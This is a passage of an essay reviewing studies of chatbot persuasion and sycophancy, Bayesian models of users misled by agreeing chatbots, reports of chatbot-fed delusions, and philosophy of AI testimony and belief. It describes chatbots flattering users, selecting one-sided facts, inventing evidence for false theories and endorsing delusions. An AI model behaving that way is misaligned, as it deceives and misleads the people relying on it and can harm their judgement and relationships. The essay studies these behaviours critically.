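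True beliefs fared better when participants considered what to tell others. Before and after the conversation, Costello and colleagues asked them to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Among participants who heard the case against a theory, the share willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. The case for a theory had much less effect. Arguments from Claude and from Grok each raised the share willing to post in support by slightly under 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. Perhaps people are not confident enough in a newly acquired belief to post it publicly, or perhaps they know that others would think less of them. Nobody posted anything, but if people behave this way online, false beliefs from a chatbot will spread less readily than corrections.

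Apart from this caution about posting, most of truth's advantage in these experiments depended on what the AI would produce. When models could invent evidence, people moved about as far towards false theories as away from them. An instruction of a few lines made the true side's effect more than twice as large as the false side's, and GPT-5.2 behaved much the same way without one. The developer can build in this advantage, and whoever runs the chatbot can remove it unless the developer has made that hard. When anyone can download and modify a model, nobody may be able to prevent its removal.

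An honest chatbot can also lose its advantage if people distrust it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held views about the economy that most economists reject. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to persuade them of the economists' view. Some participants first read that its training data favoured the political party they opposed, and warnings of this kind made it less persuasive. Such warnings would be useful if the chatbot were misleading people, but here they made accurate arguments less effective against mistaken beliefs. Participants who couldn't check the arguments had no way of knowing whether the chatbot was misleading them.

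Truthfulness instructions are also limited by the accuracy of the model's sources, which is hard to see in experiments on conspiracy theories. Nearly all the theories in these experiments were false, and people have published detailed rebuttals of many of them for decades, so GPT-4o had good material to draw on. Training a model to make only claims that its sources support will favour errors when those sources are wrong or out of date. A chatbot that refuses to argue for any theory its sources reject would also have refused in the rare cases where the theory later turned out to be true.

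## Whether agreement from a chatbot distorts belief

In the experiments on conspiracy theories, the researchers chose which side the chatbot argued, but in ordinary use the side it takes often depends on the user's own opinion. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the truth. A sycophantic chatbot may make people more confident in false beliefs, even though it promotes no particular view.

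Suppose Anna is 60 per cent confident that a famous engineer designed her town's bridge. She mentions this to a chatbot on three days, and each time it agrees. She treats it as a source that is right 70 per cent of the time, so she gives each agreement a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Her odds rise from 1.5 to 3.5, then to about 8 and finally to about 19, which makes her 95 per cent confident. But if the chatbot would have agreed whoever designed the bridge, the true likelihood ratio was 1 each time, and she should still be 60 per cent confident.

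Most chatbots disagree sometimes. Suppose this one agrees automatically half the time and otherwise gives an honest answer that is right 70 per cent of the time. It will then agree with Anna 85 per cent of the time if she is right and 65 per cent of the time if she is wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. One agreement should therefore raise her confidence only slightly, from 60 to about 66 per cent. One disagreement should lower it from 60 to about 39 per cent, as much as if the chatbot were always honest, because it disagrees only when it is answering honestly.

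### How often chatbots agree, and why

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) cite a test on medical and mathematical questions in which models behaved sycophantically in 58 per cent of cases. The models changed a correct answer to a wrong one in about 15 per cent of cases, which means that much of the agreement did not introduce an error.

Models also side with users in personal disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models affirmed what the writer had done in 51 per cent of cases. In politics, *AI Pandering* reports that chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in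 60 to 90 per cent of conversations and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts to different users.

The usual explanation for why chatbots agree with users is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) show mathematically that a company could have a reason to make its model sycophantic even if agreement earned no reward. In their model, users don't know how reliable the chatbot is on their subject, and the company wants it to look as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, the company does best by shifting some answers towards what users already believe. It would still do best by distorting answers if users checked them all equally often, but it would then exaggerate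 how far they differ from users' beliefs.

### Examples chosen to fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths analyse a chatbot that supplies examples instead of simply agreeing. In their model, a user trying to work out a pattern tells the chatbot her guess, and she makes more probable guesses more often. An unbiased chatbot would reply with an example drawn from the world, and after enough of these she would find the truth. The sycophantic chatbot replies with the kind of example she would expect to see if her guess were right. She doesn't know this, so she applies Bayes' rule as if the example came from the world.

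Users' average confidence in each hypothesis stays where it started, because the chatbot's examples only reflect what users already expected. But each user becomes more certain. If everyone starts out 60 per cent confident in one of two hypotheses, about 60 in every 100 users eventually become almost certain of it and the other 40 almost certain of its rival, regardless of which is true.

In this model, knowing about the sycophancy would protect the user completely. If she realised that the chatbot had built the example from her guess, she would see that it could have produced the same example even if the guess were wrong, so her confidence in the guess would not change.

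To test the model, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural first guess is narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two.

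| Sequences from the chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The sequences chosen to fit participants' guesses all obeyed the true rule. The selection misled people only by omitting sequences that would have shown their guess was too narrow. The large drop in confidence among people who saw random even numbers was mostly justified, since about 70 per cent of them still had the rule wrong at the end.

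The result for the ordinary chatbot is harder to interpret. GPT-5.1 may have offered examples like 8-10-12 because they are the obvious way to continue 2-4-6, not because the participant had guessed that the numbers go up by two. Batista and Griffiths themselves suggest that models may favour examples that keep a conversation consistent. Random even numbers were also an unusually helpful comparison, because a sequence such as 14-2-40 rules out most narrow guesses at once. The experiment shows that examples chosen to fit people's guesses can leave them wrong and slightly more confident, but it is weaker evidence that chatbots normally choose such examples to agree with users.

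### A perfect reasoner and a sycophantic chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. The simulated user starts at 50 per cent. In each of 100 rounds:

1. She states an opinion, choosing each answer as often as her current credence in it suggests.
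2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of data, each with a 60 per cent chance of supporting the truth.
3. It reports one of them. If it is being sycophantic in that round, it reports whatever will most raise her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, and makes something up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She updates by Bayes' rule.

The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic and ran 10,000 conversations at each level. They counted how many users became at least 99 per cent confident of the false answer at some point.

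A user who thinks the chatbot is impartial multiplies her odds on an answer by 1.5 after each report that supports it, so she becomes 99 per cent confident in the false answer once reports for it outnumber the others by 12. This happens in less than 1 per cent of conversations with an impartial chatbot. It happens in half of conversations with a chatbot that is always sycophantic, because the opinion she happens to voice first determines which answer the later reports favour. Even when a tenth of replies are sycophantic, the rate is clearly higher than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that makes up reports at random does less damage, since its errors do not follow her opinions.

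Chandra and colleagues then stopped the chatbot from making anything up. Fewer users went badly wrong, but still more than with an impartial chatbot. When a user states the false answer, at least one of the two pieces of data supports it 64 per cent of the time, and the sycophantic chatbot can report that one. An impartial chatbot would report support for the false answer only 40 per cent of the time. The selection of true data misleads users, as with the true but misleading arguments for conspiracy theories.

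They also simulated an informed user, who knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies but has to work out during the conversation how often it is sycophantic. Far fewer of these users became confident of the false answer, but the rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic. Above 50 per cent, the rate fell because heavy sycophancy is easy to detect. When the chatbot could report only true data, its sycophancy was harder to detect, and the risk kept rising as sycophancy increased.

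Chandra and colleagues conclude that telling users about sycophancy would help but would not solve the problem. However, Bayes' rule keeps the risk to an informed user low. Someone who starts out 50 per cent confident and understands the chatbot correctly will become 99 per cent confident of a falsehood in at most about one in 99 conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. The large effects in the simulation therefore come from users who reason perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot. The researchers are right that even a tiny risk affects many people when a billion use chatbots, but a small share of users also become confident of falsehoods when the chatbot is impartial.

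*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) uses a different model, in which sycophantic feedback amplifies a user's initial belief beyond a critical threshold. The user's opinion can then settle into either of two stable states, one of them delusional. If real users have such thresholds, a modest reduction in sycophancy could make a great difference to someone near the threshold and almost none to anyone else.

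The simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' model learns only from the chatbot for 100 rounds. A real person may also talk to her doctor about vaccines, and what the doctor tells her does not depend on what she last said to the chatbot.

### Experiments on opinions and quarrels

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 participants to test whether agreement from a chatbot distorts belief, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the standard version, a version told to validate their views, or a version told to question them. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used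 GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

The validating chatbots made people more extreme and more certain in their attitudes, while the questioning chatbots had the opposite effect. But the standard models had no effect on political attitudes, as Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. The experiments therefore show what a deliberately sycophantic chatbot can do, but give little reason to think ordinary ones were having that effect.

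In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, some sycophantic chatbots gave participants facts that supported their side, and others validated them without giving any facts. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain participants' views were, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. People seem to behave more like the users in the two formal models, who respond to evidence without allowing for how the chatbot selected it, than like Anna, who counted every bare agreement as confirmation. This fits the evidence view, but here responding to evidence does not bring people closer to the truth.

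A more extreme attitude to gun control is not a factual error. Rathje and colleagues also found that people who had talked with sycophantic chatbots rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Those higher self-ratings are easier to criticise, because a few minutes of conversation about abortion provide very little evidence of how anyone's intelligence compares with other people's.

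Cheng and colleagues studied whether people thought they were in the right in a dispute. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a situation where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, but they did not know about this judgment. They then read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the Reddit users. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

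| Experiment | Effect on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The figures are points on seven-point scales and compare people who got sycophantic replies with people who got critical ones. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault in 75 per cent of their letters, compared with 50 per cent for those who had read sycophantic replies.

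The comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the flattery rather than the criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because readers often took neutral replies as approval. In the imagined disputes, the Reddit verdict gives some standard for judging who was misled. In the real conflicts, nobody knows who was right, and a chatbot that always disapproves could talk an innocent person into apologising. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which again suggests that people were responding to what the chatbot left out.

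Participants preferred the flattering version. They rated its replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. Rathje and colleagues found a similar preference, and their participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased.

### Whether knowing about sycophancy protects people

In both formal models, knowing how the chatbot works protects users a great deal. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on 2,610 people. Everyone talked to the same sycophantic version of GPT-4o about a real conflict. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first said only that the chatbot was an AI, the second warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong,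 and the third added that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

Both explicit warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither had a significant effect on how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

The result is less conclusive than the title suggests. The researchers had decided in advance to call a label ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For the sense of being right, the confidence intervals for the two explicit warnings reached 0.19 and 0.20, so a small benefit remains possible. A benefit of that size would still leave most of the problem in place, since the gap between the sycophantic and critical chatbots in the live conversations studied by Cheng and colleagues was roughly 0.6 standard deviations, judging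 from its confidence interval.

People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than others. But an informed user in the simulation also works out how likely each reply would have been if she were wrong. A banner doesn't help people with that calculation or supply the arguments the chatbot left out, so they can know that a reply is one-sided and still have nothing to weigh against it.

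### Ordinary levels of sycophancy

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the most important test with contrary results. They asked 1,510 Americans to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest, how to share money with a stranger and how much tax someone owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided at once, talked for a few minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or talked with a version told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

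The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62 per cent of the points it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, reducing the gap between their choices by 0.22 standard deviations, from about 1.03 without a chatbot. It also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 per cent of whom had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

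The more sycophantic version raised the share of supporting points to 77 per cent, which removed the benefit. Even this much sycophancy did not make participants' choices more extreme than they would have been without AI, and their choices were about as far apart as if they had decided alone.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to be agreeable and discount their agreement. Someone who expects 70 per cent of a chatbot's points to favour her leaning should become less sure of it when only 62 per cent do. In support of this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than people who used it less. That comparison was not randomised, and the experiment did not measure what participants expected. A simpler possibility is that many participants had not thought of the points against their leaning, and that these points, 38 per cent of the total,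 were enough to change some minds. The researchers found no sign that opposing points carried extra weight, but this analysis was also correlational.

Most of the tasks measured choices, and few people have strong feelings about how much of a small sum to invest. Political opinions and quarrels are different, because people may want to hear that they are right. But neither set of experiments found that ordinary chatbots made people more extreme, so on this point they agree more than the papers' titles suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite a study by Sun and Wang in which agreement from a chatbot increased people's trust in it but left their attitudes to self-driving cars largely unchanged.

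The preference for flattery also seems to have limits. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' results, because their participants were choosing between approval and disapproval. Users may want a chatbot that is mostly on their side but not one that agrees with everything. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their experiment's opening messages to 102 other models. All of them raised more supporting points than opposing ones, but models had not become more sycophantic since 2024.

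### Reports of delusion

Some heavy users have come to believe things far stranger than anything in these experiments. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who started using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. By early 2026, the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 such cases. Torres and another user, Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a major mathematical discovery, both carried on even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

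In the chat logs analysed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 37.5 per cent of chatbot messages told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) counts 28.6 per cent of chatbot messages as endorsing a delusion, compared with 15.3 per cent of user messages. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influence each other fitted the conversations better than one in which only the users influence the chatbots.

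These records show that chatbots endorsed and elaborated delusions, but not how many people would have been well without the chatbots. Some people develop delusions every year whatever technology they use, and with about a billion people using ChatGPT each week, some will be talking to it when that happens. Someone who is becoming manic may also talk to a chatbot for longer because she is unwell. The logs come from people whose conversations went wrong, so they contain no information about users who received the same flattery and were unaffected. Even the order of messages only suggests that the chatbot's endorsements fed the delusion, since a growing delusion could produce both the chatbot's next endorsement and the user's next claim.

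Comparing users of more and less sycophantic models would provide better evidence. If sycophancy is a major cause of delusion, new cases should be rarer among otherwise similar people who use the less sycophantic model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes a benchmark in which ChatGPT-5 was much less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and challenged users more. Language models played the users, so the benchmark measures the chatbots' behaviour and not the rate of delusion.

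### Friends and chosen news sources

The objection is right that this error is not peculiar to AI. People have always had sources that agree with them. Friends take our side in quarrels, and readers choose newspapers that share their politics. Chandra and colleagues mention the yes-men who surround powerful people, and teenagers who make each other more anxious by repeatedly confirming each other's worries. If a friend would support Anna whatever she had done, that support has a likelihood ratio of 1, just like a sycophantic chatbot's.

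Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot's reply had just as much influence when some participants were told that a person had written it. If people allowed more for bias in a person than in a chatbot, the human label should have weakened the effect. The researchers did find some support for the idea that people know their friends are biased but think of a chatbot as neutral. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair, and its approval had more effect on those who thought the adviser objective.

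A chatbot can match one person's views more closely than a newspaper or search engine can. A partisan newspaper prints the same stories for all its readers, and some will not suit a given reader. A search engine comes closer, because people often search for the risks of caffeine when they already suspect it is harmful, and get results to match. But it can only retrieve pages that exist. A chatbot can write a new argument for a theory that only one person holds, and revise the argument whenever she changes the theory. It is also available at any hour, whereas friends get tired of a subject. Friends are also partly independent of one another, so if three friends who sometimes disagree with someone all support her, she has learned more than she would by asking one chatbot three times.

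It is unclear how much worse this makes a chatbot than a friend. The Reddit users in the study by Cheng and colleagues were strangers with no reason to be kind, and the researchers selected posts where those users had judged against the writer. Friends who heard the same stories might have taken the writer's side as often as the models did. A loyal friend might also have raised a smaller share of opposing points than the 38 per cent that Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot raised.

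## Whether a system without beliefs can give people reason to believe

A pharmacist who tells a customer the maximum dose of a drug normally believes what she says and expects to be held responsible if she is wrong. Suppose Anna instead asks a chatbot how much paracetamol a healthy adult can take in a day. It correctly answers that the limit is 4 grams, and she believes it. If the chatbot has no beliefs and nobody takes responsibility for its answer, Anna's reason for believing it can't be the same as it would have been at the pharmacy.

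In Bayesian terms, Anna still has evidence as long as the chatbot is more likely to answer "4 grams" if that is the limit than if it isn't. But some philosophers think that testimony, or being told something by someone, gives the hearer more than evidence. If they are right, Anna is worse off asking the chatbot than asking the pharmacist, even if both are equally accurate.

### Taking responsibility for a claim

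Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this is what makes her words a reason to believe it. A review of Moran's book *The Exchange of Words* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives an example. If a friend gets up from the couch to fetch another beer, you have evidence that there is beer in the fridge, but he hasn't promised you anything. If he tells you there is, he has freely made himself responsible for the truth of your belief.

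On this "assurance view", the chatbot's answer about paracetamol is at best like the friend's walk to the fridge. If Anna's sister doubts the pharmacist's figure, Anna can send her to the pharmacist, who has to defend it or take it back. The chatbot will also defend its answer if asked, but it loses nothing if the defence is bad.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) go further in *The Testimony Gap*, arguing that AI output is "evidentially worthless" unless some person vouches for it. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that asserting something means committing oneself to defend it and to accept what follows from it. Brandom imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor. But the parrot has not committed itself to the claim that the thing is coloured, or that it is not green,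 and nobody can blame it for a mistake. Sparrow and Flenady think AI output is like the parrot's squawk.

That goes too far. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, quote the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker's remark that we do not count tree rings as testifying to the age of a tree. Nobody vouches for tree rings, yet they are excellent evidence of age. Sparrow and Flenady themselves allow that someone can watch a machine over time, conclude that its outputs match the facts, and believe them on that basis. Anna can therefore have a reason to believe the chatbot's figure even if nobody vouches for it, although she has nobody to hold responsible if it is wrong.

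Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, doubts that an assurance gives a hearer any more reason to believe what is said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes her case of an eavesdropper. Suppose a man in the queue overhears the pharmacist's answer to Anna. The pharmacist has assured only Anna, but if the man knows as much about the pharmacist as Anna does, his belief seems just as well founded as hers.

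The eavesdropper's case doesn't quite show that Anna could do without an assurance, because the person he overheard had given one. Someone who knows she will be held responsible for a dose is likely to check it, and the eavesdropper benefits from her care as much as Anna does. Nobody took that care over the chatbot's particular answer. But the assurance helps here by making the answer more reliable, and an answer can be reliable for other reasons.

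### A teacher who disbelieves what she teaches

The absence of belief matters most on the transmission view, which holds that a hearer can't learn from a speaker what the speaker doesn't know. People who hold this view compare testimony to memory, since nobody can remember what she never knew. Knowing something requires believing it, so on this view a chatbot without beliefs could not pass on knowledge of the paracetamol limit, however often it was right.

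Lackey's best-known counterexample is Stella, a primary school teacher and devout creationist. Stella does not believe that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but she prepares a lesson from good textbooks and teaches that they did, because she thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports. Her pupils believe her, and Lackey thinks they learn something their teacher does not know. Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words* explains Lackey's general conclusion that hearers learn from a speaker's words rather than from her beliefs.

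Lackey still requires the testimony to be reliable, safe and sensitive, according to Zimmerman's (2008) review of *Learning from Words*. Roughly, a statement is safe if it could not easily have been false, and sensitive if the speaker would not have made it had it been false. The chatbot's answer can meet these requirements. If the limit had been 3 grams, the medical texts it learned from would have given 3 grams, and the chatbot probably would have too.

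Sycophancy can prevent a correct answer from giving someone knowledge. Suppose Anna had asked, "It's 4 grams, isn't it?", and the chatbot had said yes but would have agreed just as readily to 6 grams. Its answer would still have been correct, but neither safe nor sensitive. On Lackey's account, Anna would have a true belief about the limit but would not know it.

Stella is an imperfect model for a chatbot because, although she disbelieves one claim, she has many beliefs about textbooks, evidence and her duties, and these explain why her lesson is accurate. Her case shows that a speaker need not believe the particular thing she teaches. Whether a source with no beliefs could teach in the same way depends on whether something other than conscientiousness can make what it says accurate.

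The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that some defenders of the transmission view have also revised it to require only that the first person in the chain knew the fact. Stella's pupils meet this requirement because the biologists who wrote her textbooks knew about *Homo erectus*. Anna meets it too, because pharmacologists established the limit for paracetamol and wrote it down. The revision doesn't help when an AI finds something no one knew before. When a model detects disease in a new chest X-ray, no one knew about the disease beforehand, yet a radiologist with good evidence of the model's accuracy can surely learn about it from the model. Lackey and others have objected to the revised view on other grounds.

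### Reading an answer like a thermometer

If nobody needs to believe an answer or vouch for it, Anna might treat the chatbot as she treats a thermometer. Freiman and Miller explain that for the philosopher Ernest Sosa, instruments and speakers both give us knowledge because their outputs reliably match the truth. The "man in the street" relies on his satellite navigation without knowing how it works, and he relies on what people tell him in much the same way.

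Sanford Goldberg accepts that instruments can be reliable but distinguishes them more sharply from people. We can assess how a person formed a belief by all the standards of good reasoning, but Goldberg thinks we can't assess a mere instrument that way. A thermometer, for example, can be inaccurate but not gullible or careless. On either account, Anna needs the chatbot to be accurate about doses, but it doesn't have to mean anything by its answer.

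Freiman and Miller object to Sosa that people say many false things, so testimony in general is not reliable. Sosa could answer that hearers rely on particular people about particular subjects. Freiman and Miller's other objection, which is more useful here, is that people have to establish the reliability of instruments by comparing them with one another. For example, the world's standard time is a weighted average of several atomic clocks, none of which is perfectly steady, and technicians recalibrate any that drift. Early water and mercury thermometers gave different temperatures in the same lukewarm bath until scientists worked out why.

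People can check a chatbot in the same way, for example by comparing its answers about 500 common drugs with a pharmacists' handbook. If the answers match, Anna would have good reason to believe its figure for paracetamol. But unlike a thermometer, a chatbot will answer almost any question, and a good record on common drugs is weak evidence about its accuracy on rare ones, let alone on immigration. The record also becomes less informative whenever the developer changes the model. Agreement among five chatbots on a dose may be much weaker evidence than agreement among five clocks, because the models may share a mistake.

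Anna probably hasn't seen any such record. Philosophers disagree about whether she would need one to believe a human speaker. Reductionists think a hearer needs positive reasons to consider a speaker reliable, while non-reductionists think she may believe what people tell her unless she has reason to doubt it. One argument for the second position is that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to have some sense of when not to trust others. Because this argument relies on human dispositions, it doesn't justify believing a machine in the same way.

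Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no reason to doubt the report, but she has no reason to believe it either, because she knows nothing about how aliens use notebooks. The first people to use a chatbot were in a slightly similar position. Most users now have some experience of chatbots and have heard about their mistakes, so they have some positive reasons to believe what chatbots write, although these are often vaguer than their trust would require.

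### Quasi-testimony and bullshit

Freiman and Miller propose a category called quasi-testimony, which falls between human testimony and instrument readings. It covers announcements and other outputs that function like assertions although no person asserts them. They list four differences from human speech: machines are not playful or imaginative, they work only in the contexts their programmers planned for, they make different kinds of error, and they lack the moral worth of a person.

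They wrote this before ChatGPT existed, and the first two differences no longer apply to language models, which will write a poem about paracetamol as readily as a dosing schedule. The difference in errors still matters to Anna. A knowledgeable pharmacist is unlikely to be wrong about a common painkiller, so if she answers hard questions fluently, Anna has some reason to trust her on easy ones. A chatbot's skill at hard questions may be weaker evidence that it will get easy ones right.

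Freiman (2024) later proposed the term "AI-testimony" for output that states something, seems to the recipient like a human's, and is produced and delivered without any other human's direct involvement. The answer about paracetamol meets all three conditions. But an answer of 6 grams would meet them too, so Anna can't use the category to decide whether to believe what she reads. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* accepts AI testimony but argues that quasi-testimony is an unnecessary category. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis, recommends treating an AI as if it were a human testifier where that helps to answer a question, without claiming that it is one. That is a sensible way to use the word, but it doesn't settle when the comparison is a good one.

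Other philosophers think the comparison gives chatbots too much credit. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* discusses a 2024 paper of the same name by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. They take the term from Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished bullshitters, who don't care what is true, from liars, who do care and try to hide it. They argue that language models are indifferent to truth, even when their output is true, because developers design them to produce convincing text. They are confident that ChatGPT produces "soft" bullshit, which involves no intention to mislead anyone about the speaker's aims, and think it may also produce "hard" bullshit, which does.

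By this definition, the correct paracetamol answer could be bullshit, since Frankfurt says that bullshit "need not be false". If so, Anna can't tell from the label how likely the answer is to be right. People who don't care whether a dose is right will often get it wrong, so their indifference is a reason to distrust them. But if tests show that a machine gets doses right, its indifference is no reason to distrust it, just as we don't distrust a thermometer because it doesn't care about the temperature.

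A model's output can also depend on the truth without the model caring about it. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be truthful, it made far fewer false claims in support of conspiracy theories. The instruction could hardly have worked unless the model could distinguish true claims from false ones, at least roughly. Hicks, Humphries and Slater can reply that this is still not concern for the truth, and they are probably right. But it matters more to Anna that the answer depends on the facts than that anyone cares about them.

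### Whether language models have beliefs

One premise of the argument so far is that chatbots believe nothing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" suggests a way to test this. Taking the intentional stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and seeing whether that helps predict what it does. Interpretationists think that having beliefs is just being predictable in this way.

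Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran such a test on nine language models. They gave each model 500 cases of each of three problems: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case they asked 16 separate questions. Three asked for a likelihood, such as how likely the patient was to have the disease, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

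Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. In one version, the model should choose "yes" if the probability was above one third. In another, "yes" was a bet that won 2 points if the event happened and lost 1 if it did not. In a third, missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm. In all three, someone who wants the best average result should say yes when the probability is above one third.

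The researchers then assumed that a single hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's credence, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For each decision, they fitted a simple rule:

odds of choosing "yes" = k × (odds of the hidden credence)^b

Here b must be positive, so a higher credence always makes "yes" more likely. The larger b is, the more sharply the model switches from no to yes at a particular credence. If the rule works, an observer can estimate the hidden number from some of the answers and use it to predict the others.

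For the most capable models, predictions put the answers in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less consistent. They often said yes only at a higher probability when the decision was worded as a bet, an effect that largely disappeared in the strongest models.

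This is good evidence that the best models answer related questions consistently, but consistency alone is weak evidence of belief. A hospital calculator that worked out one risk score for each patient and based all 16 answers on it would be perfectly consistent, yet few people would say it believed anything about the patient. An interpretationist, however, can accept that the calculator has a very simple belief. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

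Other researchers have looked for beliefs inside the models. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Applied to the paracetamol limit and similar facts, they come to this:

- Accuracy: the state marks claims as true that are true, at least on subjects the model should know about.
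- Coherence: a model that marks "the limit is 4 grams" as true also marks "the limit is eight 500-milligram tablets" as true and "the limit is not 4 grams" as false.
- Uniformity: the model marks truth in the same way for drug doses as for capital cities.
- Use: the model relies on the state in producing its output.

Meeting one requirement is not enough to show that a model has beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe, a small program that reads a language model's internal activity, to tell whether the model was processing a true or a false sentence. It was accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". But when Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences with "not" in them, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after they had trained the probe on some negated sentences. The probe had apparently detected something that correlated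 with truth in the original sentences, such as whether a statement is commonly repeated. A second method, which looked for coherence, was also fragile. These failures show that beliefs are hard to find in a model, but they don't settle whether models have any.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans came to track the truth because it helped them do so. Predicting the next word of a medical text may likewise be easier for a model that represents which doses are correct. Their reply refutes the argument as Herrmann and Levinstein state it, but shows only that such representations are possible.

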